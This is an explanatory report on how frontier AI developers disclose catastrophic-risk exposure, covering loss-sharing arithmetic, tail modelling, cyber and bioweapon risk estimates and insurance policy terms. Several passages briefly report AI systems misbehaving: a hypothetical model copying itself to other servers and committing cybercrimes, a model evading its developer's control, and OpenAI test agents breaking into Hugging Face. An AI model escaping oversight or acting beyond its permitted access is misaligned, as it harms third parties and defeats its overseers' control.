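# How AI Developers Disclose Catastrophic Risk and the Assumptions Behind It

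## What exposure an AI developer keeps, and who might be told about it

Catastrophic risk disclosure means telling people outside a company how large a loss its products could cause, how likely that loss is and who would pay for it. Insurers do this routinely, but developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series) have only recently started.

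Suppose a model contributes to an event that costs $500 billion, such as a cyberattack that shuts down power and payment systems in several countries. Insurers would probably cover a small part of the loss. The developer would pay what courts ordered until its money ran out, and victims and governments would bear the rest. Only the developer can estimate these shares today, and much of its estimate would be guesswork.

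Anthropic partly disclosed its exposure in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Risk factors fill 93 of the document's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company conceded that covering a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The passage is candid but gives no amounts, so investors learn that a loss could exceed the insurance, but not by how much or who would cover the rest.

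Outsiders know less about OpenAI, which has delayed its own listing, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reported. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them.

### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic tail risk is the small chance that misuse or failure of a model causes a very large loss, such as mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. "Tail" refers to the far end of a probability distribution, where these losses fall.

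California's legislature has supplied a working threshold. In the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, it defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. The incident must also take one of three forms:

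- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The legislature's definition excludes harm from information that was already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would probably not qualify, even though they would add up to $2 billion.

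SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts about five to eight companies that meet that description. Losses of $1.1 billion and $500 billion both exceed the law's threshold for catastrophic loss, although they would be divided very differently among the people who pay. SB 53 governs what developers must assess and report, but leaves who compensates victims to ordinary liability law.

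The legislature's findings separate malicious uses from malfunctions, and the distinction also applies to a developer's financial exposure. Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as a terrorist asking for help with a pathogen. Failure occurs when a model causes harm nobody asked for, or when a safeguard against misuse does not work. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) gives an example of a pure failure, in which a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

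The same attack can involve both misuse by outsiders and safeguards that fail to stop it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic said in its prospectus that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its Claude Code tool to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, and that the group succeeded in a few cases. If a similar attack caused billions in damage, the developer would blame the hackers over the victims' objection that its safeguards had failed.

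### How a loss divides

The arithmetic of who pays is simple once the inputs are on the table. Call the gross loss *L*, meaning the whole loss before insurance pays anything. Call the developer's insurance cover *c* and the assets it has available for claims *A*. Assume for now that the policy has no deductible and that the developer is legally liable for all of *L*. Then:

- Insurers pay *I* = min(*L*, *c*), the loss or the limit of the cover, whichever is smaller.
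- The developer pays *D* = min(*L* − *I*, *A*), the remaining loss or everything it has. This is its retained exposure.
- Others bear *L* − *I* − *D*.

Take a hypothetical developer with $0.3 billion of cover and $130 billion of assets.

| Gross loss | Insurers pay | Developer pays | Others bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.3bn | $0.7bn | $0 |
| $10bn | $0.3bn | $9.7bn | $0 |
| $130.3bn | $0.3bn | $130bn | $0 |
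| $500bn | $0.3bn | $130bn | $369.7bn |

The developer in effect insures itself against losses up to $130.3 billion. Others bear everything above that, which is about 74% of a $500 billion loss. Insurance pays 30% of a $1 billion loss, but only 3% of a $10 billion loss and less than 0.1% of a $500 billion loss. Doubling the cover to $0.6 billion would make a real difference to the smallest loss in the table but almost none to the largest. The section on insurance covers what real policies pay.

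The hypothetical developer's $130 billion is close to what Anthropic held on June 30, 2026. The company then had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus figures quoted by the blogger TheZvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Its November listing brought the company about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The three figures total $211.1 billion, ignoring whatever the company has earned or spent since June. If the hypothetical developer had that much, it would leave others with $288.9 billion of a $500 billion loss.

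*A* is far lower than Anthropic's market value because market value is what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, and victims cannot collect it. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The first day of trading raised that to around $2 trillion. The company could turn some of this value into cash by selling new shares, if investors were still willing to buy them.

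Economists and lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. This depends on the size of the loss, so the hypothetical developer is judgment-proof for a $500 billion disaster but not for a $10 billion one, which it can pay for. Trout notes that lawyers have long observed that insolvency limits liability in practice. This limit weakens the incentive to be careful, because a company that can lose at most $130 billion has no financial reason to treat a $200 billion accident differently from a much larger one.

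It is debatable how much this matters for the largest developers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treated developers as partly judgment-proof and argued for compulsory insurance partly for that reason. A year later he had changed his mind about how much this mattered. He considered a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one firm, and judged it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI might be unable to pay, but Anthropic now has several times that sum in cash. He also doubted that the chief executives of OpenAI or xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident.

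His test stops at $20 billion because commercial insurance stops there, so it does not cover the losses in the bottom row of the table. A developer's balance sheet still determines what victims can collect, even if he is right that it affects the developer's conduct less than competition and overconfidence do.

### Why the developer may pay less

The formula treats *A* as fixed, but a disaster would probably shrink it, starting with the share price. A lower share price would not reduce the cash a developer already has, but it would close off the easiest way to raise more. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, including a competitor's, could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Several developers could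 therefore need new money at the same time, from the same frightened investors.

Computing contracts are a second drain. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $70 billion over the next 12 months, Business Today reported, and most of its cloud agreements are noncancelable. Its contracts with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But its revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, and the company has warned that this mismatch could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit.

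If the hypothetical developer faced the same bill and its customers left after the disaster, $70 billion of fixed payments would reduce its $130 billion to $60 billion within a year, well before most mass litigation ends. Others would then bear $439.7 billion of the $500 billion loss.

In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral usually collect from it first, and victims with injury claims generally share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Suppose that suppliers hold $200 billion of claims against the same developer, that victims hold $499.7 billion, and that both groups share the original $130 billion in proportion to their claims. Victims would receive about $92.8 billion, and the loss borne by others would rise to $406.9 billion. Other obligations would also draw on the same money. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers,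 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover.

Another assumption, that the developer owes all of *L*, would often be false. Under ordinary negligence rules, a claimant has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Causation is hard to prove when a criminal's decision stands between the model and the damage, or when many companies' AI agents interact. Trout thinks that, unless the law changes significantly, developers are unlikely to be liable for various harms caused by such interactions. Courts also often reject claims from people who lost income but suffered no injury or property damage, and a long outage would leave a great many people in that position.

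There is little precedent to go on. Moran (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Whatever its outcome, the case concerns the danger of a disaster, not liability for losses from one that has already happened.

If the developer legally owes only part of the loss, *J*, then *J* replaces *L* in the first two lines of the formula. If courts held the hypothetical developer responsible for $4 billion of a $10 billion loss, insurers would pay $0.3 billion, the developer would pay $3.7 billion, and others would bear the remaining $6 billion. Victims would not be fully compensated even though the developer remained solvent. A developer that reported only its retained exposure would therefore look safer the less the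 law required it to pay.

### Who could use the information

Four groups might want to know the split: investors, regulators, the public and users. They would do different things with it.

Investors decide whether to hold the company's shares or bonds and at what price. A shareholder can lose no more than her investment, so she cares most about the company's retained exposure and the chance of a loss big enough to wipe the company out. Beyond that point, the size of the disaster hardly affects her investment. TheZvi gives the extreme case, that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds perform identically. Lenders care more about who would be repaid before them. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade.

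The loss borne by others matters most to regulators, because they can act on it. They could require a developer to buy more insurance, hold more assets or strengthen its safeguards before release. Trout's 2024 proposal borrows three measures from nuclear power, namely a legal cap on liability set well above what developers could pay, compulsory insurance, and a government scheme for risks that no insurer will take. He suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. A legislator could not judge that figure without some idea of *L*, *c* and *A*. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of certain risk assessments, but these need not cover who would pay for a loss.

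Most of the loss falls on the public. People who never bought anything from the developer cannot ask it for a discount or switch to a competitor, but they can vote, campaign for a compensation fund or a stricter law, and decide as taxpayers whether they accept backing the industry financially. They may already be backing it by default. A company that expects a government rescue treats its own losses as capped, a distortion that economists call charity hazard.

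Users, including businesses that build on a model, choose a supplier and decide how much to let the model do. Trout describes one firm's coding agent introducing a bug into another firm's core platform and causing widespread shutdowns. A customer worried about that could keep the agent away from critical systems, buy its own insurance or negotiate an indemnity. Before relying on the indemnity, the customer would need to know what else the developer owes, because if the developer went bankrupt, even an uncapped indemnity would pay only a share of its remaining assets.

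All four groups need the assumptions along with the figure. The same hypothetical $500 billion event left others with between $288.6 billion and $439.7 billion of the losses, depending only on the date of the balance sheet and what happened to the cash afterward. The groups also need the return period, which is the average time between losses that exceed the reported figure. Two developers might each report an exposure of $10 billion, one expecting to exceed that loss once in 100 years on average and the other once in 1,000 years. Without the return period, the two reports look the same, although losses above $10 billion are ten times as frequent for the first developer.

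This calculation can quickly go wrong even with sums written into contracts, as Anthropic's computing commitments show. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by TheZvi, put the company's cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years. TheZvi's own total for compute is roughly $800 billion. Business Today gives more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, for purchases and leases together. All three may be right, but nobody can subtract any of them from *A* without knowing which contracts the figure includes, when the payments fall due and how much a supplier could still claim after renting the same chips to someone else.

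## How the size of a catastrophic loss is estimated, and what the estimate assumes

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate losses, as there is for car crashes, so Trout expects anyone insuring against them to rely on causal models, as nuclear insurers do. A causal model breaks a disaster into a chain of events, with a probability for each link, and is used to estimate how often the whole chain would occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind, on reactor accidents, in 1975 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

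### From scenarios to a loss curve

An estimate for AI would take five steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one names a cause, a target and a type of harm, such as a criminal group using a model to shut down a water company.
2. Estimate how often each scenario happens. For an attack, this is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds.
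3. Estimate what each event would cost, as a range of possible losses with a probability for each.
4. Combine frequency and cost. A computer can simulate 10,000 possible years, drawing events and losses at random, and rank the years by total loss. The ranking gives an exceedance curve, which shows the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount.
5. Read off the results. The tenth-worst of the 10,000 years gives roughly the 1-in-1,000-year loss, and the average of the ten worst gives the average loss beyond that point.

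The average is needed because a return-period loss doesn't reflect the size of the losses beyond it. Two developers could both report a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $20 billion, even if losses beyond that point averaged $30 billion for one and $2 trillion for the other.

### How much depends on the tail

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of losses that are usually moderate and occasionally enormous. Suppose that events costing more than $1 billion (*x_m*) happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average. Under the Pareto distribution, the chance that one of these events costs more than some larger amount *x* is (*x_m*/*x*)^*a*, where *a* is the tail index. Events above *x* therefore happen 0.02(*x_m*/*x*)^*a* times a year. The *T*-year loss is the value of *x* at which this rate equals 1/*T*, which works out as:

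*T*-year loss = *x_m*(0.02*T*)^(1/*a*)

For a return period of 1,000 years, 0.02*T* is 20, so the loss is $1 billion times the square root of 20, or about $4.5 billion, if the index is 2, and $20 billion if the index is 1.

| Return period | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | $1.4bn | $2bn | $2.7bn |
| 1,000 years | $4.5bn | $20bn | $72bn |
| 10,000 years | $14bn | $200bn | $1,937bn |

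The three columns differ by less than a factor of two at 100 years, but by a factor of 137 at 10,000 years. Even a century of records would contain only about two events, so it would hardly help anyone choose between the columns. A loss above $130.3 billion, the point at which the hypothetical developer runs out of money, would occur about once in 850,000 years if the index is 2, but about once in 1,500 years if it is 0.7.

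The index also determines whether an average loss exists. The average equals the area under the curve that gives the chance of exceeding each amount. Up to *x_m* the area is *x_m*, because every event in the example costs at least that much. Above *x_m* it is the integral of (*x_m*/*x*)^*a*, which is finite and equals *x_m*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is greater than 1. At an index of 2, the average event therefore costs $2 billion, and losses beyond the 1-in-1,000-year point average $8.9 billion.

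If *a* equals 1, the area between *x_m* and an upper limit *M* is *x_m* ln(*M*/*x_m*), which grows without limit as *M* increases, so the average is infinite. Losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, so each tenfold increase in *M* adds $2.3 billion to the area. If *a* is below 1, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before, so the average is also infinite.

Real losses are finite because there is only so much to destroy, so a model can set a ceiling on them. But when the index is below 1, the average loss a developer reports depends largely on the ceiling it chooses. With an index of 0.7, for example, the average event costs about $50 billion if no loss can exceed $10 trillion, and about $103 billion if the ceiling is $100 trillion. With an index of 2, the same change makes almost no difference.

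### Estimates for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model estimates the expected annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per successful attack.

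The team first used threat reports, case studies and expert review to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve progressively harder tasks on two benchmarks, or standardized tests. The benchmarks were Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

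The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then revised their estimates. This took so much work that they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts.

In the scenario that both Claude and human experts assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors widened the gap, and the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as Claude's. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore be too low.

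AI at the level of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that reduction arose because Claude tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. Those ranges cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

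Their results are also averages (the expected annual damage worldwide from each type of attack), not a 1-in-1,000-year loss. The team acknowledges that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that experts find such tails hard to judge by intuition, and that decision-makers might prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a given amount. A developer would still have to estimate that probability across a range of amounts and work out what share of the worldwide damage involved its own models.

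Language models also agree with one another far more than people do, so a developer that uses several of them as estimators could easily mistake their agreement for knowledge. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed even more closely.

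### Estimates for biological attacks

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. According to the institute's paper, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a biological engineering consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. People who attend such workshops may worry about the subject more than most, but the superforecasters gave similar answers.

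The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards), and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

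Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so within months of the survey. By the median expert's reasoning, the relevant figure was then closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

A follow-up survey compared forecasts with the results of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with language models and the internet and some with the internet alone. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast among 77 forecasters was that 27% of those with language models and 12% of those without would complete the three main tasks. Only 5.2% and 6.6% did, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40%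 and 30%.

The same forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Expressed as return periods, that range runs from once in 20,000 years to once in 100 years.

When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and the range narrowed. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may have been conformity. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the forecasters said they would raise their estimates if novices did better with newer models. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

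These surveys asked people for the final probability. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead estimated each step in one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus. He started with the number of people at different levels of scientific training and estimated that about 89,000 could make a virus without being stopped. After allowing for how few would want to, he put the chance of an attack at about 1% a year. He thought a fifth of attacks would start an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, and his simulations gave a final probability of 0.15% a year.

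Righetti then supposed that AI helped attackers plan and added 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates able to make an influenza-like virus. The estimated annual probability of an epidemic rose to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He valued each life at $8.75 million, a figure from US government guidance, which puts the loss from the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

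That $100 billion could easily mislead a reader of a developer's accounts, because most years would bring no epidemic. About once a century, one would kill an average of 2.5 million people, a loss of about $22 trillion at the same value per life. A reader who looked only at the 1-in-200-year loss would see nothing from this scenario before AI, because the epidemic would then happen only about once in 670 years. With AI, that reader would see an epidemic near the middle of Righetti's severity range.

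The figure of 2,000 expected deaths is also the median of his simulations, and the median is lower than the mean when a few outcomes are extremely large. His 90% range runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed estimates, their mean is about 9,000.

Righetti drew on the history of natural epidemics to estimate severity. He assumed that deaths per epidemic follow a Pareto distribution that falls off faster above about a million deaths. Most of the sources he compared implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

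Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Righetti chose experts who had published differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The reviewers' combined medians were close to his, perhaps partly because they had read his draft first. But on several inputs, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain of estimates, from about tenfold for the number of capable people to a hundredfold for the risk of an epidemic and a thousandfold for deaths.

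*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a newer survey that covers much more than biology and questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. At 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. A developer combining the probabilities of its own scenarios would also have to assume how those scenarios are related.

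### The assumptions a reader would need

A reader needs to know at least seven assumptions to interpret a developer's estimate. The examples below come from different models, so they show only roughly how much each assumption matters.

| Assumption | What the developer should state | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How hard testers tried to get the model's best performance | Epidemic risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% a year if AI matches top virologists |
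| Safeguards | How often attackers get past them | Risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4% with model safeguards and DNA screening |
| Theft of model weights | The chance that someone steals the model and runs it without safeguards | Theft could reverse much of that reduction |
| Attackers | How many would try, and how skilled they are | Estimates of ricin plots differ more than 30-fold |
| Correlation | Whether copies of one model fail together | A 1-in-1,000-year loss rises from $2.1bn to $100bn |
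| Time horizon | The period the estimate covers | A risk of 0.3% a year becomes about 3% over ten years |
| Legal causation | The share of the loss courts would assign to the developer | The developer's share could fall to zero with no change in the gross loss |

Correlation between failures has the largest effect in the table. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a failure costing $100 million. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one in a typical year, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss is $2.1 billion. If a single flaw makes every copy fail at once, the expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but a $100 billion loss occurs once every 100 years on average. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, consider this kind of shared failure the clearest new problem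 that AI poses for insurers.

The number of attackers is hard to estimate because foiled and abandoned plots often never become public. Righetti counted about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts told him that more than ten people a year intended to use it. An error of that size matters more when the tail is heavy. In the Pareto example, a 30-fold increase in frequency multiplies the 1-in-1,000-year loss by about 5.5 at an index of 2 and by about 129 at an index of 0.7.

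Assumptions also interact. When Righetti raised only the share of science graduates who could make a virus, to about 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would attempt an attack, to one in a million, left expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Raising both pushed them above 100,000. If better AI makes attacks both easier and more tempting, testing one assumption at a time will understate the risk.

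Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues did not have to consider theft separately because they assumed that attackers already have full access, since determined ones can usually get past today's safeguards. If thieves had a 10% chance of obtaining and using the weights, and theft raised the Forecasting Research Institute's risk estimate from 0.4% back to 1.25%, a rough calculation puts the combined risk at about 0.49%. That is an upper estimate, because DNA suppliers would still screen orders after a theft.

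A 1-in-1,000-year loss has a 0.1% chance of occurring in the year the estimate covers. The estimate does not cover the following 999 years, when both the AI models and the attackers would be different. A developer would have to say which models the figure included and whether it allowed for upgrades during the year.

Legal causation affects only who pays, so a developer should report the gross loss before working out its own share. Leung and colleagues point out that an AI loss can come from the model's output, a malicious prompt, a compromised tool or a person's decision to rely on the model, so the developer's share is open to argument.

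Which assumption matters most varies between models. In the nine cyber models, none of the four factors consistently drove either the increase in risk or the uncertainty. In Righetti's baseline, most of the uncertainty came from how many trained biologists would want to attack and how bad the worst epidemics could be. For a developer reporting its most extreme losses, the tail index and correlation probably matter more than any test of the AI model, because both can change the result more than tenfold even if the model's abilities stay the same.

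### Whether the numbers are falsely precise

Critics think a figure such as 0.3% implies knowledge that nobody has. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes existing studies of AI and biological risk as early-stage, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, note that traditional risk assessment requires engineers to specify in advance how a system can fail. This works for a reactor but poorly for a general-purpose model that people use in many settings. Righetti himself says it is hard to tell a 1-in-100-year event from a 1-in-10,000-year one without long observation.

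The forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 200, which supports the critics, at least in their objection to reporting a single figure. The Pareto table also supports them, because it gives "$72 billion" to two significant digits even though the figure depends on an index that nobody has measured for AI.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that developers who avoid numbers still have to judge the risk. Many developers set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model crosses one. Murray and colleagues object that this approach doesn't measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. They argue that publishing numbers at least lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

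Another argument is that every release decision already implies a probability of disaster, but it implies only an upper limit, which depends on how much of the loss the decision-maker counts. Suppose releasing a model brings society $10 billion a year in benefits and could contribute to an epidemic costing $20 trillion. For someone who counts the whole loss, the release is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the annual probability of that epidemic. A developer that stood to gain the same $10 billion and could lose at most $130 billion might accept a probability of up to 7.7%. Outsiders could therefore infer very little from its decision to release about how likely it thought the epidemic was.

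Rough estimates can still settle some decisions. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, without the safeguards and screening, the median expert thought AI added 0.95 percentage points to the annual risk. That is 19 times the 0.05-point limit, so the added risk would exceed the limit even if the estimate were ten times too high. With both measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.1 points, close enough to the limit that a modest error could change the decision. These figures cover AI as a whole, so one developer's contribution would be smaller and harder to estimate.

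Developers can avoid inventing frequencies by analyzing scenarios without assigning them probabilities. For example, a developer could publish the estimated loss if thieves stole its best model and used it to shut down a country's payment system for a week, and show who would pay. A regulator could give every developer the same scenario and compare the answers.

Without probabilities, readers would not know whether to expect a catastrophic event once in 50 years or once in a million years. Jackson and colleagues say this makes it difficult to prioritize safeguards, set risk thresholds and compare policies. A developer that omits a scenario as too far-fetched has still made a judgment about its probability, but hasn't shown it to readers.

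Jackson and colleagues describe a compromise, developed by Wisakanto and others, in which assessors place each risk in a band and record their assumptions and uncertainty. A developer could pair each scenario's loss with a band such as "between once in 100 and once in 1,000 years". The bands would have to reflect the forecasters' disagreement, since a single tenfold band would cover only a small part of their 200-fold range. But they would give readers more information than a scenario alone, and would imply less precision than an estimate of a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $72 billion.

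Loss estimates are most reliable for comparisons. If an estimate assumes 30 times too many attackers, the estimated risk is 30 times too high both with and without a safeguard, so the error cancels out of the percentage reduction. The full error remains when the developer uses the estimate to decide how much capital to hold or how much insurance to buy.

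## What insurance covers and what it leaves with the developer

Large companies rarely buy all their liability insurance from one insurer. A broker assembles a programme in layers, often called a tower, and each layer pays only once the one below it has run out. The company itself pays the bottom layer, called the retention. A primary insurer pays the next layer and usually handles the claim. Excess insurers pay above that, up to the programme's total limit.

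Suppose the hypothetical developer pays the first $25 million of a loss, known as its retention. Its $300 million of cover applies above that, in a $50 million primary layer followed by excess layers of $100 million and $150 million. A $200 million loss would cost the developer $25 million, the primary insurer $50 million, the lower excess insurer $100 million and the upper one $25 million. A $1 billion loss would exhaust all three layers and leave the developer to pay $700 million, made up of its $25 million retention and the $675 million above the top layer.

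Each insurer can buy reinsurance. If the primary insurer passes on 60% of its $50 million layer, it risks only $20 million. The developer still claims the full $50 million from the primary insurer, so reinsurance matters to the developer mainly when it is buying cover, because insurers that cannot pass on AI losses sell less.

### The terms that send losses back to the developer

A developer may still have to bear a loss that falls within its coverage limits if the policy wording excludes it. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Under that wording, a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint, and a company that sells only AI would have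 very little cover left.

Small differences in causation wording also affect how much an exclusion removes from coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* contrasts exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss with exclusions of claims "arising out of" AI output, which reach much further. If a factory burned down after an engineer followed a chatbot's faulty maintenance advice, the claim would be for fire damage, but it would arguably arise out of the advice, so the broader exclusion could apply.

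A developer can lose cover through a broad definition of AI in an exclusion or a narrow one in a policy written to cover AI. The standard US exclusion defines generative AI as a learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition treats a system that only returns text the same as an agent that acts on its own. Bloomberg Law reports that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Both conditions would be difficult for a developer that releases a new model every few months and concedes, as Anthropic does, that it cannot fully control what its models do.

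Insurance policy wording that predates AI can also leave losses uncovered. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CSIS, a post-mortem written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised them to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, insurers may not have to pay for damage caused by a rogue agent.

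Aggregation clauses determine whether linked claims count as one loss or many. Suppose a policy covers up to $300 million per event above a $25 million retention, and a flaw in a model costs 1,000 customers $1 million each. If the claims count as one event, insurers pay $300 million and the developer pays $700 million. If they count as 1,000 events, every claim falls below the retention and the developer pays the whole $1 billion. But if two incidents cost $325 million each, the developer pays $350 million if they count as one event and only $50 million if they count as two and the policy has no annual limit.

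Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Courts traditionally look for closeness in time and place, which is little help when one faulty dataset produces errors for months in many countries. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies could specify the linking factor, for instance whether errors traceable to one dataset count as a single loss. Readers could not tell from a developer's policy limit alone how losses would be grouped. They would also need the retention, the main exclusions and the aggregation clause.

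### What developers have bought

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which CSIS says it obtained through the broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the newspaper's report contained conflicting figures, and that $300 million was the most that might be insured. That maximum would be 0.5% of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors by then. It is also unclear which losses the cover includes, so outsiders cannot assume it would pay for an epidemic or a blackout.

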